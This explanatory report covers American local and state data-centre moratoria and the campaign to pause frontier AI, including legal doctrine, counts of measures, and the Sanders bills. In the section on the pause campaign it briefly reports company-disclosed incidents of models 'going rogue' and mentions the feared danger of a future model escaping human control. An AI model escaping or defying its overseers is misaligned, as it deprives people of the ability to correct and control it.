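# Data-centre moratoria and campaigns to pause AI: aims, coalitions and prospects

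## What the two campaigns ask for and how they arose

Two campaigns try to stop or slow artificial intelligence by political means. The data-centre campaign asks towns, states and the US Congress to halt the construction of data centres, the sites that house the computers on which AI runs. The pause campaign wants governments or the companies to pause work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and their successors. The data-centre campaign is mostly American and mostly local, and it has won several hundred town, city and county measures, the great majority of them in 2026. The pause campaign began with an open letter in 2023, has groups on both sides of the Atlantic, and has not yet won a law.

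### What a data centre does for AI

Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to restrict the industry, describes data centres as warehouses for servers, chips, storage and networking equipment. They are much older than the AI boom and still carry ordinary online services. According to Tilton's *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026), the campuses that developers now build for AI need far more land, energy and water than the cloud-service data centres that American cities have long hosted. The largest campuses, which the industry calls hyperscale, often cover more than a million square feet.

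AI companies need these sites to train models and to run them. To train a model, a developer feeds it a vast body of text and other data in batches and corrects its internal numbers after each one. A single chip would take lifetimes to finish, so developers split the work among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which run for weeks or months. The chips exchange results constantly, so it helps to put them close together, on one campus or a few linked ones. Each generation of frontier models has tended to take more computation than the one before, so a site that was big enough for the last model may be too small for the next. Running a finished model also takes computation for every answer, so demand for chips continues after training ends and grows with use.

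Electrical power is a better guide to a data centre's computing capacity than floor area, because chips improve and operators pack them at different densities. It also determines how much generation and wiring a utility must provide. An AI chip, with its share of networking and cooling, draws more than a kilowatt, so a hundred thousand of them need a steady supply of more than 100 megawatts (MW). *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reports that a typical AI-focused data centre consumes as much electricity as 100,000 households, which is roughly 120 MW at the American household average of about 1.2 kilowatts. Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* cites estimates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Department of Energy that this share will reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

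### Four demands

*Moratorium Nation* (2026), an open dataset by the researcher Michael Bommarito, describes a moratorium as a temporary halt in which a local government stops accepting or approving applications for some kind of development, usually for 6 to 12 months. The government is supposed to use the time to study the effects and write permanent rules. Terms vary widely. Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously for 150 days and exempted existing projects, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The Memphis council tied 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5. Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027.

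Those last two cases come from Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. The headline says "ban", but the four cities in the article had adopted temporary pauses, which are often confused with bans. A ban has no end date, and few places have adopted one. The National League of Cities published a tracker in August 2026 that listed three: Marshall County in Indiana, St. Charles in Missouri, and Monterey Park in California, where 88% of voters approved the measure, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. A pause can turn into a ban, though. According to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, Groton, Connecticut, first paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500.

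A developer that meets the conditions set for a data centre can build it, whereas under a moratorium no developer can get a permit until the pause ends. Pennsylvania now requires data-centre companies to fund their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and obtain the local government's consent before the state will issue permits. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one project, along with hiring and wage targets. The weakest form of condition is a promise, such as the one Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others made to President Trump in March 2026 to build or buy new generation for their data centres and pay for infrastructure upgrades. In practice, the difference between conditions and a moratorium can be small, because a government can set conditions so expensive that nobody builds.

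A pause in frontier AI, unlike a data-centre moratorium, would stop the development of models above some level of capability or computing power, wherever that work goes on. The fullest American version is a bill from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a review process in place, and would permanently forbid superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore cover a model that only equalled people, although most writers use the word for something well beyond human ability.

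Either campaign could get what it asks for without advancing the other's aim. A town that bars data centres does not affect a laboratory that trains its next model in another state, and a pause on frontier development would still let companies build data centres for cloud storage or for running existing models. Some proposals deliberately link the two, such as the federal bill that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, introduced in March 2026 to stop data-centre construction until national safeguards are in place.

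### From single sites to a national wave

The first American moratoria on computing sites targeted cryptocurrency mining rather than AI. Bommarito's record begins with a handful in Washington state in 2018 and lists almost no others through 2023. Moratoria became much more frequent in 2025, as proposals for large data-centre campuses reached places that had no zoning rules for them.

Local governments in Georgia were early to pause data centres. The working paper *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) describes how DeKalb County adopted a 100-day pause in July 2025 after a developer proposed a campus on about 95 acres at Ellenwood. Douglas and Coweta counties had acted months earlier. The DeKalb commissioners cited diesel generator fumes, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electric rates, but not what the computers would be used for. By April 2026, at least 24 jurisdictions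 in Georgia had paused data centres, as had 34 communities in Michigan.

The dispute in Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, shows the scale of project that prompted opposition. The developer planned 300 MW on a 120-acre campus, which by the household measure above is the demand of some 250,000 homes. The Rockefeller Institute of Government reports that more than 350 residents came to the town board's monthly meeting in May 2026, and the board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium.

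Bommarito's later figures, charted for Axios in Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026), show 8 new moratoria in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. Totals are harder to establish, and published counts differ widely. In October 2026, Davis and Olson reported more than 300 local moratoria, while ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave a figure more than 50% higher. An August count in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* was higher than both.

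| Total | Date (2026) | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | August | Local governments that adopted or attempted a moratorium or permanent ban (National League of Cities) | Route Fifty |
| More than 300 | October | Local moratoria | Davis and Olson |
| Nearly 500 | October | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban | ABC 10 News San Diego |
| Over 530 | August | Local laws that ban or restrict data centres (Heatmap) | Georgetown Climate Center |
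| Nearly 700 | August | Local measures, including zoning changes, of which 84% were in force or enacted (FracTracker Alliance) | Tilton |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from definitions. The FracTracker Alliance, which maps energy and data-centre development, includes zoning updates and measures still under debate, and the League acknowledges that its list is incomplete. Bommarito's April total of 222 includes moratoria on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage, although most of the measures concern data centres. The figure of more than 300 is probably low, because Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, had already reported that many bans and moratoria by the end of June, and local governments have kept adding to them. The number of measures is rising under any of these definitions. Of the 213 measures in Bommarito's April inventory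 that carry a date, 59 date from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026, before the June surge.

In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which covers permits for facilities of 50 MW or more. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that a few weeks later most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Early moratoria responded to a particular developer's plans for a particular site, but over the summer governments began to act before anyone had proposed a project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found local and state governments doing so from Alaska to Florida. In Boise, Idaho, for example, the council approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 10 November, with no application for one on file.

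Greenwood cites a tally by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, of 47 local ballot measures on data centres that had gone to a vote in 2026 by 4 November. The side that wanted tighter control won 46 of them. The votes took place only where the issue was already contentious enough to reach a ballot, so they don't represent national opinion.

### From an open letter to street protests

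The pause campaign began among researchers. In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. PauseAI, a protest group that started in the Netherlands, took up the demand the same spring and spread to other countries. In October 2025 the institute organised another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe.

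The demand reached the US Senate in the summer of 2026. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development. All three companies had just reported incidents in which their models went rogue, and Sanders reminded them that they had said they would stop if their systems became too risky to control (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). In early September he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He then unveiled the bill with Casar. Its endorsers included employees of leading AI companies, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*, names and quotes two of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at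 Google DeepMind.

Street protests have also grown, from a low base. On 20 October activists held a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and leaders from civil rights groups and national unions had launched in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, far fewer than had attended the board meeting in Lysander. PauseAI's London rally on 21 November was larger. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's Albanian-language report, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, puts it in the hundreds.

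The two causes have started to mix at protests. At a rally outside OpenAI for a pause in AI development, some protesters carried signs about water and data centres. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include Food & Water Watch and National Nurses United as well as Stop the AI Race, and the call to join mentions careers and backyards alongside human extinction. On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion, an environmental group, and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people through London to demand both AI regulation and a halt to data-centre expansion.

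### The questions in dispute

Some of the alleged harms can be measured. Researchers can answer many questions about water, electricity and household bills from meters and utility accounts, and some about jobs from tax and payroll records. They cannot measure the danger that a future model escapes human control in this way, so supporters of a pause have to rely on argument, on incidents with present models and on warnings from people inside the laboratories.

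People can accept the harms and still think a halt is the wrong remedy. Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, emphasise holding companies accountable. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Route Fifty that policymakers should address the growing demands on the grid without singling out data centres. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, rejected a national moratorium because he thought it would give China the lead in AI. That objection applies at least as strongly to a pause in frontier development.

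It is also unclear how much the campaigns help each other. Local opposition gives pause advocates public support they never had on their own, and every project that is permanently cancelled reduces the supply of computing power. But a blocked project may move to another county. A mayor who objects to the electricity costs can accept a data centre if the developer pays them, which does not address the concerns of people who fear the models themselves.

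The builders are well ahead of the campaigns. Davis and Olson mapped 539 planned data centres and 181 under construction in October 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis told them that the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, about a thousand times New York's threshold for a hyperscale site. The firm also said that work on nearly half of this capacity had already reached an advanced stage.

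## How a data-centre moratorium works in law

A data-centre developer needs several approvals from the town or county, such as a rezoning, a site plan approval and a building permit. A local moratorium suspends some or all of these. The developer keeps the land and can usually put it to other uses in the meantime. States can also suspend the permits they control, and a few did so in 2026.

### From trigger to extension

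In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito describes five stages of a moratorium. The first is the trigger, usually an application for a very large campus in a place whose zoning code does not mention data centres. An old code may treat them as ordinary industry and permit them "by right", meaning officials must approve any project that meets the standard rules. Council members who dislike the proposal then have few grounds to refuse it. They can change the code, but that takes months, and a developer who files in the meantime may gain a vested right to a decision under the old rules. A moratorium keeps out such applications while the council changes the code.

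Local governments adopt moratoria quickly, often within a single cycle of meetings. Ohio councils can skip the usual three readings by declaring an emergency, which takes a supermajority. The text normally commits the government to a study and sets an end date. During the study, planning staff look at how other places regulate data centres, check whether the local water, power, sewers and roads could support one, and draft amendments to the code. Few local planners have dealt with generator emissions or grid capacity, so they often need consultants.

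The council may adopt permanent rules and lift the pause, let it expire with nothing in its place, or rescind it early, for instance because the developer has withdrawn. If the study runs late, the council can try to extend the pause, but most places that allow this require it to explain what it has done so far and why it needs longer. Some moratoria end on a fixed date or when new rules take effect, whichever comes first. Mason, Michigan, tied its 90-day moratorium to a new zoning district in this way and lifted it after less than five weeks.

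### Where towns get the power, and where they lack it

American states hold the police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. They delegate part of it to towns, cities and counties, mostly through zoning statutes based on a model the US Commerce Department published in the 1920s. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld zoning and told judges to leave a zoning decision alone if its merits are "fairly debatable". Courts give moratoria the same deference, so a developer who can show only that a pause is unwise will lose. The developer has a better chance arguing that the town had no power to adopt one.

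At least 18 states have statutes that govern local moratoria, and their terms vary widely. In California, a council needs a four-fifths vote and a finding of an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The moratorium lasts 45 days at first and can be extended to a total of two years. Wisconsin allows twelve months and one six-month extension, while Vermont allows two years initially. Oregon requires local governments to notify a state agency 45 days before the final hearing.

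In most other states the power to impose a moratorium is implied. Some states grant "home rule", under which a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Others follow Dillon's Rule, under which it may do only what the state has authorised. Many states apply different rules to cities and townships. Ohio, Michigan and Georgia have no moratorium statute, yet they account for 93 of the 222 moratoria that Bommarito found. Many moratoria therefore rest on unsettled law. No Ohio appeals court has ruled directly on whether moratoria are valid, and no Michigan appeals court has upheld one longer than six months.

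Pennsylvania and Virginia are the two states whose highest courts have denied localities the power to impose moratoria. According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that the power to enact a zoning ordinance does not necessarily include the power to suspend one. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule strictly. When Fairfax County froze site plans in the 1970s, the state's supreme court found no express or implied grant of authority for the freeze and voided it.

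The Virginian rule matters to the industry because northern Virginia holds about 13% of the world's reported operating data-centre capacity. Loudoun County, at the centre of that cluster, has told residents that it cannot legally impose a blanket moratorium. Instead, in March 2025 its board ended by-right approval for data centres in key industrial districts, so each new project there needs a special exception. The board let applications accepted before February 2025 proceed under the old rules. A rural township facing its first application lacks Loudoun's planning staff and decades of experience with data centres.

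State legislatures can expand or limit local governments' power to restrict data centres. A Pennsylvania bill introduced in 2026 would let municipalities prohibit them, and the state's new local-consent requirement already gives municipalities a say over individual projects. In 2025 West Virginia barred counties and cities from limiting any data centre that the state certifies as "high impact". The law exempts these projects from local zoning, noise and lighting rules but sets no comprehensive state standards to replace them. By late 2025 some state legislators were planning bills to restore local control. New Jersey forbids nearly all development moratoria, whatever the industry.

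### What courts ask of a temporary halt

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that permanently removes all economic use of land automatically counts as a taking. The ruling left open whether a temporary ban on building also automatically counts as one. If it did, governments would have to compensate landowners for every planning pause.

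Ten years later, the Court answered this question in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*. The agency had stopped development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months, under two successive moratoria, while it wrote a land-use plan. The landowners argued that the agency had taken all of their property for those months by denying them any use of it. The Court refused, by six votes to three, to treat those months as a separate piece of property. Land under a temporary ban still has value because it can be used once the ban ends, so the ban is not automatically a taking.

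Owners can still claim compensation case by case. Courts weigh the economic harm, the interference with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A data-centre moratorium should usually do well on economic harm, because it stops one use and leaves the owner free to build a warehouse or a factory, whereas the Tahoe moratoria stopped nearly all development. The greatest legal risk comes from a developer who bought land because the zoning allowed data centres and has already paid for engineering. Columbia Law School advises drafters to exempt applications already on file and to allow for hardship, which removes much of that risk.

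The length of a moratorium matters most in court. The Court upheld 32 months at Tahoe but suggested that judges should view a moratorium of more than a year with "special skepticism". Harvey County, Kansas, voted in January 2026 to pause data centres until the end of 2028, longer than the Tahoe halt, and would have to show that it needed the time. In 1976 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a moratorium is valid only if the government adopts it in good faith, begins its study promptly and then moves quickly to new rules. Courts elsewhere have taken the same approach, so a council that pauses construction and then does nothing loses its best defence.

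Other moratoria fail on procedure. A South Carolina appeals court struck down a halt on building permits because the council had adopted it by a simple motion, when suspending an ordinance requires another ordinance. Georgia's supreme court has held that a truly temporary moratorium does not need an ordinance, so councils there act by resolution. A county that approves one campus and then declares a moratorium as soon as a second developer applies may also face a claim that it singled out that developer without a rational reason.

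### How well local governments draft them

*Moratorium Nation* is the most detailed study of what these texts contain. Bommarito gathered about 4,400 documents and built two overlapping datasets from them. The first, the April 2026 inventory, lists 222 moratoria across 30 states. He excluded federal bodies, private organisations and repeat extensions of the same measure. About 207 of the entries mention data centres, though some were still proposals. The second contains 348 texts that he analysed clause by clause, more than four-fifths of which concern data centres.

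Among the 154 moratorium texts that gave a length, the median was 365 days, and half specified between six months and a year. Local governments seem to have settled on the longest period that courts accept without particular doubt.

The drafting is often poor. About 59% of the texts do not define what they regulate, so a developer can argue that its building is a "server farm" or a "colocation center" and therefore outside the pause. Where councils do set a size limit, developers can build just below it. About 77% contain no exemptions, not even for projects that already have permits, although exemptions are the simplest protection against a claim for compensation. Nearly two-thirds state an intention to study the issue, but a quarter have no findings of fact, the part that judges rely on most.

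These percentages may overstate the problem somewhat. Many of the documents are meeting minutes or motions, which wouldn't normally include a full legal text, and Bommarito thinks his method missed some boilerplate elsewhere in towns' codes. Still, the pattern fits how quickly the moratoria were adopted. Most of these councils were reacting to an application or a crowded meeting, and few had a model to copy.

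Extensions are harder to measure. Bommarito counted 17 extensions among 98 moratoria, or about 17%, using an earlier and smaller set of texts. Most of those moratoria were less than a year old and had not yet come up for renewal, so the share that councils eventually extend is probably higher.

### What local moratoria turn into

Three Georgia counties that acted in 2025 had different outcomes. In Coweta County, a petition against Project Sail, a proposed campus of roughly 830 acres with a reported cost of $17 billion, drew about 1,750 signatures. The county adopted a 180-day moratorium and replaced it with a permanent data-centre ordinance in December 2025, without needing an extension.

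Douglas County was the first in the state to act, with a 90-day pause in March 2025. That pause appears to have expired with no new ordinance, although there may be a replacement that Bommarito did not find. Troup County's 90-day moratorium seems to have ended the same way, despite a proposal there for a campus that would draw nearly 600 MW. Ninety days is long enough for a small zoning amendment but too short for a full study, so councils that choose this term will often have to extend it or let it expire with the work unfinished.

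DeKalb County's 100-day pause was due to end on 16 October 2025. The commissioners renewed it that month and again in December, extending it to June 2026, almost a year after it began. Meanwhile, staff worked on changes to the county's comprehensive plan and on a system of five classes of data centre, each with its own rules on location. A court would probably count this work in the county's favour, but each renewal gives a developer a new chance to argue that the pause has become a ban.

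Where a moratorium does produce rules, they tend to regulate data centres rather than exclude them, and few places have gone from a pause to a ban as Groton did. White County, Indiana, limits generator tests to between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., requires water studies and makes developers guarantee the value of nearby homes for 20 years. East Wenatchee, Washington, which has the longest record, introduced interim rules on cryptocurrency mining in 2018, extended them once, and in 2019 adopted permanent standards on location, noise and proof that the local utility could supply the power. Social Circle, Georgia, went from a pause to a permanent special-permit requirement in about four months.

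A moratorium can also resolve a dispute over a project without any new rules. Howell Township in Michigan adopted a six-month pause after a developer proposed a $1 billion campus backed by Meta on more than 1,000 acres, and the developer withdrew. Elsewhere, developers have offered larger setbacks, noise limits or money for infrastructure to win approval once the pause ended. This bargaining power may be more useful to a local government than the study conducted during the pause.

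It is too early to say which result is typical. In April 2026, more of the moratoria in Bommarito's inventory were still running than had reached any one outcome, and hundreds of others followed over the summer.

### What the states have done

States hold the police power themselves, so the rulings that bind towns in Pennsylvania and Virginia would not stop those states' legislatures. By 8 June 2026, 14 states had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Virginia's bill would have covered any new data centre of 1 MW or more, whereas those in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin started at 100 MW. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed a moratorium bill by then. Governors imposed the statewide halts that took effect in New York and Texas. Oregon has also frozen data-centre permits.

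| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves out | End date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, legislature's bill | New data centres above 20 MW | Smaller sites | November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| New York, governor's order | Permits for new data centres of 50 MW or more | Smaller sites | July 2027 at the latest | In force |
| New York, legislature's bill | Siting, construction or start of operations, from 20 MW | Smaller sites | One year after it becomes law | Awaiting the governor |
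| Texas, August order | Approval of data centres' grid connections | Sites already connected | Completion of the grid audit | Full findings due 10 December |
| Texas, September order | State environmental permits for data centres | Sites that already had permits | Completion of the grid operator's review | Lifted in November |

Maine nearly became the first state to enact a data-centre moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April 2026. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed this one if it had exempted a development already under way at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Maine's towns can still adopt their own moratoria under a statute that allows 180 days at a time.

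New York had a precedent for this kind of law, a two-year moratorium imposed in 2022 on new cryptocurrency mines that run on fossil fuels. On 4 June 2026 the legislature passed a one-year halt on data centres of 20 MW or more, after cutting it from three years. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she issued an executive order that pauses new sites for up to a year while officials write rules to protect residents and the environment (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

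The New York bill is stricter than Hochul's order. Its lower threshold would block a 40 MW data centre that the order would allow, and it would also stop a finished site from starting operations. The bill requires a detailed state study of electricity, water and household rates, but the final report would be due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law, at least six months after the pause had ended. The legislature would therefore have to decide whether to extend the moratorium or let construction resume before it had the report. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reported that the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December.

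Texas imposed its pause through the electricity grid. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main grid and stopped approvals of new connections until the audit was done (Cobler and Martinez, 2026, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*). The audit also covers tax incentives, water use and effects on neighbourhoods. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, is carrying it out with the state's utility regulators. The utility AEP Ohio had earlier tried something similar on a smaller scale. It refused new requests from very large customers between 2023 and 2025, then lifted the halt on revised terms.

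A halt on grid connections does not stop a developer who plans to generate power on site, as some in Texas plan to do with gas. But such a plant needs an air permit, and construction sites need stormwater permits. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving both kinds of permit for data centres. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described the order as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election.

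The agency did not fully comply at first. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reported that two campaign groups, Public Citizen and the FracTracker Alliance, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Some construction permits had gone through an automated filing system. The agency suspended those permits, shut down the whole system and made applicants file on paper.

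Texas has since resumed environmental permits for data centres. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), Abbott's office told the agency on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency returned to its normal reviews. Abbott's September letter had told the agency to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", which comes after data collection. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects but had not published its conclusions. Public Citizen called on the agency's commissioners to resign.

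That notice did not cover grid connections. The halt on those is probably still in force, because Abbott tied it to the audit as a whole and ERCOT plans to present its full findings to the utility regulators on 10 December, for discussion a week later. The halt may also continue after Abbott leaves office. He lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. She takes office in January and could reinstate the freeze on environmental permits as easily as Abbott ended it.

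## The case for halting data-centre construction

Supporters of a moratorium argue that data centres burden neighbours and electricity customers while a few companies take the profits. They say towns approve these projects in secret, without the expertise to judge them, and can do little once a site is running. They conclude that the public needs the power to refuse a project before construction starts, which a moratorium temporarily provides.

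### Who pays and who profits

According to Local Progress, local governments have to manage the consequences of data centres while corporations keep the profits. Noise and generator fumes stay near the site, but a utility that builds a power plant or transmission line for a data centre can recover the money over decades from all its customers, unless regulators make the data centre pay. Myaisha Hayes of the campaign group MediaJustice, quoted in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), says developers disproportionately choose low-income, rural and minority communities.

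Customers may also pay for equipment that nobody needs. According to AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, utilities plan for forecast demand, and developers inflate the forecasts by requesting power from several utilities when only some will end up supplying it. If a site is never built or closes early, other customers can be left paying for the idle plant. AI Now suspects that the AI boom is a bubble, but even if it is not, a single company's change of plan can leave customers with these costs.

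The size of these costs is disputed, and regulators can shift many of them back to developers. An unfair split is a reason to charge developers more, which doesn't require a halt. The argument for a halt depends on whether towns can get developers to pay more.

### Secrecy and inexperience

Many local governments sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from telling the public about a proposed project. Of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre, 25 had signed one, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Eric Bonds, the sociologist who did the Virginia research, told the Sun-Gazette (2026) it was good that so many Pennsylvania municipalities had not signed any.

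Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, describes what non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) do in practice. When a newspaper asked how much water Google's data centres used in The Dalles, Oregon, the city sued to keep the figure secret. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials negotiated over an Amazon project for more than a year, and residents learned of it only weeks before the rezoning vote. Sometimes even officials don't know who the customer is. The development agency in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, signed its NDA with an unknown shell company rather than with Meta, whose data centre is now under construction there, according to WPR.

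Secrecy also affects the terms of a deal. The Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), written for the industry, acknowledges that NDAs and shell companies can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another. Officials told Route Fifty (2025) that they compete fiercely with other places and want to negotiate in private, while companies said they were protecting proprietary information. But when two towns bid against each other, secrecy makes it harder for each to find out what the other has offered.

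Few towns have negotiated with a data-centre developer before. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, found in *Before Breaking Ground* that local governments lack established ways to learn from each other. Its researchers also searched for community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises money or services to the host community, and found eight (*How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*). A council negotiating its first project therefore has few contracts to copy, while the developer may have built dozens of sites.

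Neither problem requires a long halt. A council can ban NDAs with a single ordinance, and Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments, according to Bisnow. Inexperience takes longer to fix, so it is the better reason for a pause of several months.

### Why supporters want to act before construction

A town loses much of its bargaining power once it approves a project. Zoning law generally lets an existing use continue when the rules change, so a new siting ordinance does little about a campus that is already there. By then the utility has also invested in serving the campus, and the town may depend on its taxes. Adelson's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* concludes that a year or two of delay is a smaller danger than decades of costs.

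States can still tighten pollution rules after a data centre is built, and utility regulators can change its electricity rates, but enforcement is harder. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, argue that ordinary fines do not deter companies worth billions, and recommend penalties that escalate to revoking permits or shutting off water. A council would hesitate to use these penalties, because closing a campus would also cut off the council's own revenue. FAS found that the enforcement terms in most agreements and ordinances were still untested.

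### Refusal as bargaining power

Astra Taylor, a writer and organiser, says democratic control of AI requires leverage. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, she describes data centres as local chokepoints. Citizens can't outspend the industry's lobbyists, but AI companies need land, permits, power and water, and local bodies control some of these. A developer racing its competitors may lose more from a year's delay than from paying for a substation. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as a means of forcing democratic control over AI, rather than as the goal.

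A separate argument concerns consent. Adelson asks who gets to decide what AI and its infrastructure mean for a community. On this view, officials wrong residents if they commit them to a project they knew nothing about, even if the terms turn out to be good. Taylor extends the argument from data centres to AI itself, and wants people to be able to refuse AI in schools and AI management at work.

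Critics on the right and left dispute that a halt gives communities power. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that blanket bans take away the leverage communities need to negotiate. That is true of a permanent ban, since a town that can never approve a project has nothing to offer a developer, but a town with a short moratorium can still approve projects when it ends. Compound Impact objects that moratoria delay projects without changing the terms, and points to Lancaster, Pennsylvania, which negotiated a community benefit agreement for a $6 billion data centre without a moratorium.

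South Dakota's approach is a stronger challenge to the bargaining argument. According to the Washington Examiner, the state rejected a moratorium and passed a law that makes large data centres cover their own costs and lets local governments block them. A town with a permanent right to refuse each project can bargain without a moratorium. A moratorium is most useful where an old zoning code allows data centres without case-by-case approval.

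### Why AI Now wants a federal halt

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, supports local moratoria but thinks they cannot solve the problem alone. It gives two reasons in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. When a data centre connects to the grid in one town, bills can rise for customers across the utility's service area, including those in towns that refused it. Developers can also avoid a moratorium by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker rules. AI Now cites a project by Elon Musk's company xAI that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, so that Memphis residents lost their say over it even though they still breathe the same air.

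Towns face a collective action problem because each can protect itself only by pushing the project onto another, and the fear of losing investment to a rival weakens all of them. A statewide halt covers more of the grid, but AI Now notes that developers can cross state borders too. A federal halt would stop them from moving elsewhere in the country. AI Now wants this halt to be time-bound, giving states, towns and utility regulators time to write their own protections, and wants any accompanying federal rules to leave stricter local ones in force.

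Even if blocked projects always moved elsewhere, a halt would not be the only remedy. National minimum standards on bills, pollution and subsidies would also stop developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. AI Now's argument therefore supports federal action, but it supports a halt only if standards would come too late for the sites now being built.

The same reasoning applies to national borders. Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability, opposes moratoria from the left in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026). She warns that they would shift the burdens to places with weaker governance and fewer environmental safeguards, and would probably concentrate wealth further. She would regulate AI as a public utility instead. Taylor replies that the public cannot win such regulation without disruptive action first.

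### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is the fullest version of the federal proposal. Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with the same main provisions on 24 June. It has not passed, though a group of House Democrats and members-elect called for it to pass on 17 November, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

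The bill covers a site of any size that companies use to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools individual components with liquid. Such equipment is typical of AI computing, so inspectors could identify a site without knowing what software it runs. This rule would probably also cover some scientific supercomputers. The bill would not cover a large cloud data centre with ordinary racks and air cooling unless it ran AI at scale.

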